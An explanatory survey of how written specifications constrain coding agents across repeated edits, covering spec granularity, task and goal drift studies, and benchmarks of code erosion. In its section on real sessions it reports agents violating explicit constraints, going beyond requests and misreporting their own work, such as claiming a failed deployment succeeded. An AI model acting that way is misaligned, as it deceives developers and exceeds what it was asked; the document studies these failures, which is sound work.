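# Written specifications as constraints on coding agents over repeated edits

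## What is a written specification for a coding agent, and at what levels can it be written?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task done. A written specification for such an agent is a text, stored outside the chat, that states what the code must do or how the agent must build it. Developers keep specifications partly because an agent that edits the same program many times can gradually move away from the task they gave it. This is called task drift, though research on prompt injection also uses the term for deviation caused by an attacker's planted instructions.

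Spec-driven development means writing the specification first and letting an agent build from it. The idea that a specification should precede code is about five decades old, but agents can read ordinary prose, so the specification no longer has to be formal or executable. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, 13,749 of which came from a single automated account. Developers or their agents first committed 99.7% of the files in 2025 or later.

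### The loop, the context window and the session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

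The context window is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Each new request includes the earlier conversation, so the prompt keeps growing, and a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Past a threshold, Codex compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version. Claude Code does the same, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. A new session starts with none of the previous conversation.

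An instruction typed into the chat can be lost when the conversation is compacted or the session ends, while a file on disk survives both and the agent can load it again. This is a practical reason to put instructions in a file, but keeping the text available doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

An iteration is one round in which the agent changes existing code, often code it wrote itself. (Bolin uses the word for a single pass through the loop, which is a much smaller unit.) If a developer asks for ten changes in ten separate sessions, then by the tenth, the agent's evidence of what the program should do is mostly the new request, any written specification, and the code from the previous nine iterations. Spec-code divergence occurs when the specification and the code no longer describe the same behaviour.

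### Specifications, context files and three ways of using them

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, proposed defining a specification as a structured, behaviour-oriented document, or a set of them, that expresses in natural language what the software does and guides a coding agent. She had tried three tools that carry the "spec" label, a word some people use more loosely for any detailed prompt. She distinguishes specifications from the general context that applies to every session in a codebase, such as rules files and high-level product descriptions. A specification matters only to tasks that create or change the functionality it describes.

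A context file contains standing project instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which typically holds code style guidelines, testing instructions and security considerations. An instruction about how to work, such as "Run the test suite before committing", belongs in a context file, while a specification describes required program behavior, such as "A client over its limit must wait".

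The distinction between specifications and context is not always clear, however. A line in AGENTS.md that forbids third-party libraries tells the agent how to build the code, so it meets the broad definition of a written specification given at the start, even though Böckeler would classify the file as context. The broad definition is more useful for studying drift because developers put binding requirements in both kinds of document.

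Specifications also differ in what they describe. A behavioural specification covers only inputs and outputs, for example through end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program from outside. A structural specification covers how the program is divided up: types, modules, function signatures and data flow. Most of the tool makers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed want implementation detail kept out of the specification, but the team estimated that 77.6% of specifications contain it. The estimate comes from a language model's judgments of 1,000 documents sampled from 266 active repositories.

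Böckeler's classification concerns what happens to the text after the first build:

- **Spec-first:** the developer writes a specification before the code and uses it for the task at hand.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the specification after the task and goes on using it to evolve and maintain the feature.
- **Spec-as-source:** the specification is the main source file, and people edit it and never touch the code.

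She placed Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit in the spec-first group because Spec Kit opens a new branch for every specification, which ties it to one change request. Tessl, then in private beta, aimed for spec-anchored use and experimented with spec-as-source. Users in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also differed. Some maintained a living specification, some added a new document for each change and kept the old ones, and a few discarded the specification after implementation.

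The choice of level matters for repeated edits. Under spec-first use, the agent making the fifth change may have no current specification to consult. Under spec-anchored use, it has one if someone has kept it updated. Under spec-as-source use, the agent regenerates the code from the specification, and the concern is whether the same text produces the same program each time. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, holds that regeneration keeps specification and code aligned by construction. This is true only if the generator follows the specification faithfully, which Böckeler's trial gives reason to doubt. She generated code several times from one Tessl specification and got varying results, though making the specification more specific increased repeatability. Her trial was an informal test of a beta product in September 2025, and she gave no measure of how often or how far the outputs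 differed.

### File level, module level, micro level

Granularity is how small a piece of code each statement of a specification governs. Three levels are enough for most purposes.

A **file-level specification** is one document that covers a whole repository, feature or task. It can be short. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a 926-word specification of an entire coding agent, covering its interface, behavioural constraints and tool loop, from which Claude Code built a working agent. Agarwal and colleagues found a median of 19 specifications of 673 words each in the repositories they sampled, excluding one tool's accumulating change records.

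A **module-level specification** states one component's responsibilities, interface, data types and permitted dependencies. Apache's *Specs*, a folder with one document for each functional area of a product, comes close to this. Each document describes the area's behaviour, its location in the codebase, the contract it must follow and any known shortcomings.

A **micro-level specification** describes a single function or behaviour: its signature, its preconditions (what must hold before the call), its postconditions (what must hold afterwards) and its edge cases. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write specifications, a function's specification is executable and consists of two small Python programs, a precondition and a postcondition.

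None of these terms is standard. "File-level" could also mean a specification paired with one source file. Tessl mapped one specification to one code file when Böckeler tried it, and brillout's *Spec-Driven Development* provides a toolkit in which an AI generates a companion text for each source file. Here, those texts count as module-level or close to it. A specification's file name doesn't reliably indicate its level either. A large repository can have an AGENTS.md in every package, with the nearest one taking precedence, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 of them at the time of the count given on the format's website.

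### One rate limiter, specified three times

A rate limiter caps how often each client may call a service. The version below adapts an example from *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, lecture slides from Emmett Witchel's UT Austin course *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). It uses a token bucket, in which tokens are units of allowance, unrelated to the model's tokens. Each client has a balance of tokens that starts full at capacity *C* and refills at *r* tokens per second. If the balance was *b* after the last call and *s* seconds have passed since, it is now min(*C*, *b* + *r* × *s*). A request succeeds if it needs no more tokens than the balance, and it uses those tokens. Otherwise it fails and uses none.

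If the capacity is 5 tokens and one token is added each second, a first request that uses 3 tokens leaves 2. Three seconds later the balance is back at 5, and a request that uses 2 leaves 3.

A file-level specification of the service might contain this:

> Every public endpoint limits each client to 60 requests a minute and tolerates short bursts. The service rejects requests over the limit.

A module-level specification of the same limiter:

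> The `rate_limiter` module decides whether a client's request may proceed. It does not queue, log or send responses. Its interface is `allow(key, now, cost) -> Decision`, where `Decision` has the fields `allowed`, `retry_after` and `remaining`. The module keeps one token bucket per key in process memory. It never reads the system clock; the caller passes `now`. It may import only the standard library.

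And a micro-level specification of its one function:

> `allow(key, now, cost)` raises an error if `cost <= 0`, before reading or changing any balance. Otherwise it first refills the balance, up to capacity. If the balance is then at least `cost`, it subtracts `cost` and returns allowed. If not, it subtracts nothing and returns denied, with `retry_after` set to `(cost - balance) / rate`, or to "never" if `cost` exceeds capacity. Two calls with the same `now` take effect in call order.

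| Decision | File-level text | Module-level text | Micro-level text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where balances live | open | process memory | open |
| Which clock counts | open | the caller's `now` | the caller's `now`, ties in call order |
| Request costing exactly the remaining balance | open | open | allowed |
| What a rejected call returns | open | three named fields, values open | values fixed |
| Zero or negative cost | open | open | error, no change of state |
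| Which endpoints the limit covers | all public ones | open | open |

A more detailed specification does not contain all the requirements of the broader ones. The micro-level text covers the edge cases but doesn't specify where to store the balances, so an agent that had only this text could write code that satisfies every line yet loses all balances at each restart. Levels can also conflict. If the service runs on two servers, a module that keeps balances in process memory gives each client two buckets and up to 120 requests a minute. This breaks the file-level rule even though the code satisfies the module-level and micro-level texts. Even the micro-level text is incomplete, because it has no rule for a call whose `now` is earlier than the previous call's.

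Witchel's slides show how agents handle decisions that a specification leaves open. Six agents (two Haiku, two Sonnet and one Opus, all Anthropic models, and one GPT-5.5) received a short prose description of the token bucket and the typed signature of `allow`. Each built the limiter and ran it on the same 22 events. All six allowed a request with a cost of zero. Five accepted a cost of −1, and in four of those builds the balance rose above capacity, because subtracting a negative number adds tokens. Five responded to a request for 10 tokens from a bucket of 5 with a finite waiting time, after which the request would fail again. The slides' intended policy rejects non-positive costs and marks oversized requests as never retryable. Six builds for a lecture are weak evidence of how often agents make these choices, but they show that agents can fill a gap in the same way and still be wrong.

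### Granularity, detail and enforcement

The amount of detail in a specification is separate from its granularity, but the literature mixes the two up. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade software packages release by release, uses "specification granularity" for five variants of one document, ranging from raw release notes to problem statements with constraints, behaviours and acceptance criteria. All five cover the same upgrade but differ in detail. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced an extremely detailed file-level requirements document, with four user stories and 16 acceptance criteria. A micro-level text can still contain almost no detail, as in "`allow` handles errors properly".

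A specification at any level is part of the model's input, and the model may or may not follow it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's context file, as context rather than enforced configuration. For developers who need to block an action, its documentation recommends a hook, which is a check that runs before the tool call.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia et al., 2024) makes a related distinction between a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which lets someone verify the result. For example, "A request costing exactly the balance goes through" is a statement specification. A test that sends such a request and checks the answer is a solution specification, and it constrains the agent only if somebody runs it and acts on a failure. Micro-level statements are easier to turn into tests than broad ones,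 so it is hard to tell whether a benefit comes from the more detailed text or from the accompanying tests.

### The claim to test

*Micro-Specs* (Galstian, 2026) makes the boldest case for narrow specifications. It is a guide on the website of Augment Code, which sells a platform for running coding agents in parallel. The guide defines a micro-spec as a rule of one to three sentences about a single behaviour, with one test attached. Its comparison table lists micro-specs as having "low drift" across regenerations and broad specifications as having "high drift", which it attributes to agents reinterpreting them inconsistently.

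The guide offers no measurement of either. Its support for the row on stability is a case study of banking microservices in which explicit security constraints cut security defects by 73% compared with unconstrained generation. The study measured defects rather than differences between one regeneration and the next, and it compared constraints with no constraints, whereas supporting the claim would require comparing small statements with broad ones. The guide's examples also don't always fit its definition. It advises splitting until a micro-spec has exactly one "When" clause, but its password-validation example has four. Galstian also concedes that agents sometimes read a micro-spec more broadly than its writer intended.

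The claim is still plausible, and specific enough to test. A fair experiment would hold the amount of detail and the accompanying tests constant, vary only the size of the unit that each statement governs, and follow the code through many edits, since regenerating a program from scratch differs from changing an existing one. It would also have to score correctness separately from consistency. All six of Witchel's agents admitted the zero-cost request, so a measure of consistency alone would have given them a perfect score on that case.

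## Why does an agent read the same task differently from one edit to the next?

A specification can stay identical across ten edits while the code, the conversation and the command output around it in the prompt all change. Models also pick each token partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can produce different programs.

An agent's reading of a task can shift when it fills gaps with its own decisions, commits early to an assumption, or treats its earlier code as evidence of what the developer wanted. It can also lose requirements when the harness summarises a long history, and it has to choose between old and new instructions when they conflict. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and much of it comes from simulated chats and a simulated trading desk rather than software repositories.

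### Filling gaps and committing early

When a specification leaves a decision open, as with the rate limiter's zero-cost requests, the finished code doesn't show whether the developer or the agent chose the rule. In a later session, the agent may choose differently or mistake the earlier choice for a requirement.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how models cope when the missing details of an instruction arrive gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task that included writing a Python function or a database query. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added a detail. A model received either the original instruction, a bulleted list of all the pieces in one message, or one piece at a time from a simulated user. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

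Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in pieces, one at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. When the same pieces came together in a bulleted list, scores were 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

Consistency suffered more than ability. The team ran each instruction ten times and defined a model's unreliability as

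*U* = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀,

the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. The 90th percentile, their estimate of what the model can do on a good run, fell by 16%, while *U* rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction ended 50 points apart on average, on a 100-point scale. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't solve this. About 30 points of unreliability remained in the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because one different token early in a conversation can change everything after it.

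Laban and colleagues trace part of the fall to premature answers. In the code and maths conversations, models that offered a full solution in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. They hypothesise that an early solution contains guesses that clash with what the user says later. But the models chose when to answer, so the gap may partly reflect instructions that invite answers that are both early and wrong. A smaller experiment kept the task fixed and varied the number of pieces it was split into from one to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two pieces.

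None of these experiments tested coding agents that use tools. The code task asked for a single function, and the model couldn't open files or run tests. Some models lost less on code than on other tasks. For example, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code, but from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. An agent that runs tests might catch a wrong guess that a chat model would keep to the end, if a test covers it.

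There is some disagreement about whether the models are at fault. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root cause is a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of model capability. They report that their method significantly reduces the performance loss across a range of models. Under either explanation, a complete specification before the first edit should help, since it leaves the model less to guess.

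### Earlier output as evidence of what the developer wanted

A new session has no record of which lines of the agent's earlier code were guesses, so the agent can take all of that code as evidence of what the developer wanted.

Laban and colleagues found signs of this within single conversations. When models received an instruction piece by piece, even their correct Python programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the whole instruction (850 characters against 668). They attribute the extra length to models building on earlier attempts and failing to discard assumptions that new information has made obsolete.

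On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the requirements one at a time. Restating all the requirements so far at every turn, which is closer to what happens when an agent keeps reloading its specification, raised the score only to 65.3. Restating them all in a final message raised it to 76.6, but the same list in a fresh conversation scored 90.9. The requirements were identical, so the gap between those last two scores came from the conversation history. For this model at least, clearing away the earlier attempts helped much more than repeating the requirements.

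Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the influence of earlier replies in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of conversations, they padded the replacements to the original length to check whether the shorter history caused the gain. Scores rose by 0.068 with padding and 0.069 without it, so length wasn't the explanation.

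The team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. Rerunning only bad conversations is likely to produce some improvement by chance. The overall effect is real but small, and seems to depend on a few influential replies.

### Patterns that outweigh the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied agents with tools over much longer histories. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. In others, the system prompt included an instruction to pursue profit temporarily and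 then return to cutting emissions.

The team measured drift by comparing the share of the budget, *φ*, that the agent invested in line with its goal in a baseline run and in the test run:

*GD* = max(0, *φ*_baseline − *φ*_test).

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run scores 0.2. A separate score measures failure to sell unsuitable stocks left over from the temporary goal.

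All four models drifted to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. The models drifted more when they spent longer on the temporary goal. They were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Agents may drift because they continue the pattern of behaviour they see in their context. Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with the same length of one repeated token, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically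 significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored goal drift from 0 to 1 based on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. Under direct pressure, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

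The results changed when the newer models took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its history to each newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. With a longer history that included 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Several others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

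The equivalent in a repository would be an agent that writes a new function to the current specification and leaves the obsolete one in place. Neither team tested this. The inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered a hospital's emergency queue. A coding agent in a new session also inherits only the code, while these models also inherited the messages and actions that led to the drift.

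More explicit wording helped GPT-5-mini, which drifted under a looser system prompt but recovered consistently when the prompt stated that the model had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. The change made little difference for most of the other models.

### Summaries and neglected requirements

Compaction can remove a requirement that the developer gave only in the chat. If a developer said early on that the rate limiter must never read the system clock, and the summary leaves this out, the agent has to infer the rule from the existing code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a memory design that keeps the original record and derives shorter versions from it, because details deleted in one rewrite can't be restored by a later one.

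Direct measurements of how often compaction drops requirements are hard to find. There is better evidence that models neglect material that is still in the prompt. In one task from Laban and colleagues, the model summarised documents that the user supplied over several turns. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% for documents from turns two and three. An agent could neglect parts of a specification file in the same way, even after reloading it.

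### Old and new instructions

Earlier instructions remain in place when the developer makes a new request. If AGENTS.md forbids third-party libraries and the developer then asks for one by name, the agent has to decide which instruction takes priority.

Menon and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. In the second, the system prompt set one goal and the next user message set the opposite. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and standard Sonnet mostly followed the user.

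A developer who updates a specification mid-session may see one model apply the change immediately and another not apply it at all. Benchmarks of changing requirements test whether new requirements override old ones in coding tasks. The outcome can also depend on whether a rule conflicts with the model's trained values.

### What developers object to in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, with agents in code editors and on the command line. It counted misalignment only where the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work.

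GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed those the evidence didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and estimated that 93% were genuine. Two researchers developed the categories over three rounds of coding, and GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode.

| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
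|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | Building infinite scroll when the developer wanted pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Claiming that a failed deployment succeeded |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Breaking a feature that worked before |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming the cache for a fault in one file |
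| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | Changing code when asked only to explain it |
| Faulty commands or tool calls | 2.87% | Running a command on the wrong path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

The causes match some of the mechanisms described above. An underspecified instruction contributed to 15.36% of all episodes and to 44.10% of those in which the agent misread the developer's intent. Acting before gathering enough information contributed to 11.11% of all episodes and 41.01% of misdiagnoses. Loss of earlier context accounted for only 4.30%. In one such case, an agent restored an interface style that the developer had already replaced.

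The most common cause, at 36.49%, was that the agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received. A more complete specification would probably prevent few of these failures, because the developer had already stated the requirement. In another 26.85% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the log. The figures for causes are less certain than those for forms. GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' final labels on 72% of causes, and the two human annotators agreed on only 65%.

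Misalignment also tended to persist across sessions in the same repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had a 51.9% chance of another, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. Flawed code carried over from the first session could explain this, but so could a difficult project or a developer who objects more readily. The logs also exclude any problem that a developer fixed without comment.

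### Scoring drift in a single change

Measuring drift that nobody complains about requires comparing the code with what the developer wanted. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system at Meta that does this for individual changes, using language models in three steps:

1. One model infers the developer's intent from the conversation, the agent's plans and linked documents. It doesn't see the code change.
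2. Another translates the code change back into a numbered list of the tasks it carries out. It doesn't see the conversation or the written summary of the change.
3. A third compares the list with the intent and gives a score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100 (major drift). It penalises unmet requests, and also unrequested changes if they are risky or clearly out of scope.

Suppose a developer asks only for the rate limiter to reject zero-cost requests, and the back-translation lists two tasks, "reject requests with zero cost" and "move balances to a database". The first matches the request, but the second is a substantial change that nobody asked for, so the score should indicate at least moderate drift.

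The team tested the scores against human labels on 118 changes, sorted into five bands. The system chose the same band as the humans for 64.4% of the changes, and most of its errors were off by one band. It was good at recognising perfect alignment and major drift, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.889 and 0.812, but scored only 0.341 and 0.409 for moderate and significant drift. This is a weakness for studying gradual drift, which may never produce an extreme score in any one change.

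In live use, authors who saw the score reduced drift between versions of a change by 5.76 points more than authors who didn't. Authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, so the score may not have caused the difference.

The method compares each change only with the intent behind that change, so ten successive changes could each score close to zero while the program moves far from its original specification. Detecting this would require also comparing the program with the original specification, and someone would have to decide which departures the developer had since approved.

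## What happens to code that an agent edits again and again?

Repeated editing can make code harder to change by duplicating lines and making functions too large. It can also stop the code from doing what the specification requires. Only the second problem is spec-code divergence, but messy code may make the next edit slower and riskier.

### A program built in checkpoints

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets its own code from the previous one and a specification of the new features, but no record of the earlier conversation. It has to build on its own design, even if that design was poor.

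One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to search Python files for exact text and regular expressions. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds search by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

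Each specification describes only the behaviour of the program as a whole. It fixes the command's arguments and output format but doesn't name any internal files, functions or modules, because naming them would give the agent part of a design. The researchers wanted to see the consequences of the agent's own choices, so they also hid the tests. The setup resembles spec-first use, since the agent has to infer the earlier requirements from its code.

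The researchers count a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. They also report an isolated score, which leaves out the earlier tests, and a core score, which covers only behaviour stated or shown in the specification.

### How erosion and verbosity work

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (*CC*), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each branch. Each function *f* has a mass based on its complexity and its source lines of code (*SLOC*):

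mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with a *CC* of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has four functions with a *CC* of 5 and 25 lines, each with a mass of 25. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. If the agent adds a feature inside the large function and raises it to a *CC* of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/460, or 0.78. If it instead writes two more functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 200/350, or 0.57.

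Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that does both counts once.

### Results over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses. No agent solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at nearly half of those the program failed at least one test of an earlier requirement.

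Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Later checkpoints may be harder, so the state of the code may not explain the whole fall.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the `main()` function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard argument parser with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for seven options.

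The team compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories:

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are not directly comparable, because an agent's step adds a set of features to a small, new program, while a step in a repository covers all changes between one randomly sampled commit and the next, often in a large, mature project.

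Erosion is also a poor predictor of failure on this benchmark, though eroded code may be unpleasant to maintain. It had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502).

Newer models have improved the solve rate only slightly. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest rate, at 16.33%. Its verbosity in that run was 0.158, below the average for human repositories, but its erosion was still 0.559. The verbosity comparison is uncertain because the leaderboard lists 341 patterns of wasteful code, while the paper lists only 137.

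### Prompts that ask for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions about quality would prevent the decline, using GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, long if/else chains and other bad habits. A "plan-first" prompt told it to plan before coding.

The better prompts cut initial erosion by up to 62.3% and initial verbosity by up to 34.8%, although the paper's abstract gives "up to a third" for both. Quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt had better code at the last checkpoint than at the first.

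Cleaner code wasn't more correct. GPT-5.5's solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. On average, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1%.

The agent received the quality instructions again at every checkpoint, much as it would reload a context file, so a missing instruction can't explain the decline. General rules about good code seem to improve the first version of the program without changing how the agent extends it. A structural specification might help more by defining where new code belongs, but the experiment didn't include one.

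### Requests to improve code that is already good

A developer may also keep asking for improvements without adding any requirement. If the code already meets its specification, the agent should eventually stop.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested this with Codex and Claude Code, using five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on 50 textbook algorithms and ten highly graded student programs, all in Java. Over ten turns, a simulated developer asked for further refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, without ever specifying what to change.

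The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, or about 15%. Before they first stopped, they rewrote an amount of code up to 31 times the size of the original codebase. They resumed editing even after declaring the task complete. Most of the gains in code quality came in the first turn. After that, complexity levelled off while the classes became more dependent on each other.

The result matters for automated loops, where nobody decides when the work is finished. However, the simulated developer was deliberately demanding, and an agent that edits when asked to is arguably just following instructions. In 60.6% of the turns when an agent stopped, it asked for a concrete goal, which a specification could have supplied.

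Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four chat models on 50 data science coding problems over 12 turns. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction such as "improve it". Pass rates for the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, were highest on the first turn and often fell to nearly 0% by the fourth. Under vague prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's code grew to more than 40 times its original length, and GPT-OSS-20B's to more than 34 times.

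The tests still checked the original task, which the model could no longer see. The fall in pass rates therefore shows what can happen when a model edits code without a specification, and it probably overstates how far pass rates would fall in a repository that keeps one.

### Debugging code that has no bugs

A request to find and fix bugs puts more pressure on a model to change something. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to debug short C++ programs, with no history and no description of what each program was for. The programs were human submissions to 20 competitive programming problems, 40 for each problem.

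They measured the damage rate, the chance that one turn breaks a correct program, and the repair rate, the chance that one turn fixes an incorrect one. The models either rewrote the whole file or replaced one block to fix the most important bug they could find. These are the rates for programs that started out correct, with the temperature at zero:

| Model | Form of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
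|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One block | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One block | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole file | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Damage did not always exceed repair. When Gemini rewrote whole files that started out incorrect, it repaired 10.1% per turn and broke 7.3%. At a temperature of 0.7, either model's whole-file edits damaged correct programs in only about 1.5% of turns.

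Some runs ended at a fixed point, where the model stopped changing the code, and others entered a cycle. In one example, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` to fix a supposed length error, then changed it back on the next turn for the opposite reason. Without a specification or a history, it had no record of having tried both.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's activations that tracked whether it judged code to be buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, Qwen made no edits, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one unrepaired.

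One unnecessary revision pass can break a lot of correct code. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a second pass over a model's answers to 164 short Python problems reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%. It fixed four wrong answers and broke 51 correct ones. The revised method let the model reply that the code was correct, in which case the system kept the original answer.

Requests for real changes can also break working code. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), previously correct code failed its tests after 7.3% to 34.0% of requests that changed its logic or how it ran.

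### Silent changes during modernisation

A change in behaviour is hardest to notice when the code still runs and its output looks plausible. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert 60 short Python 2 functions to Python 3 without changing their behaviour. They used three versions of the prompt, for 1,980 attempts in total, and compared each result with the original function's expected output.

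Twenty functions contained semantic traps, where Python 2 code can run in Python 3 but give a different result. For example, `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. Another 20 used outdated syntax or library functions, and the last 20 were controls that needed no modernisation, such as a function that adds two numbers.

Behaviour changed in 39.7% of attempts on the semantic traps, 12.7% of those on outdated syntax and 7.0% of those on the controls. The test counted even a change from the integer 2 to the decimal 2.0 as a failure. When this difference was ignored, the figure for semantic traps fell to about 26.7%.

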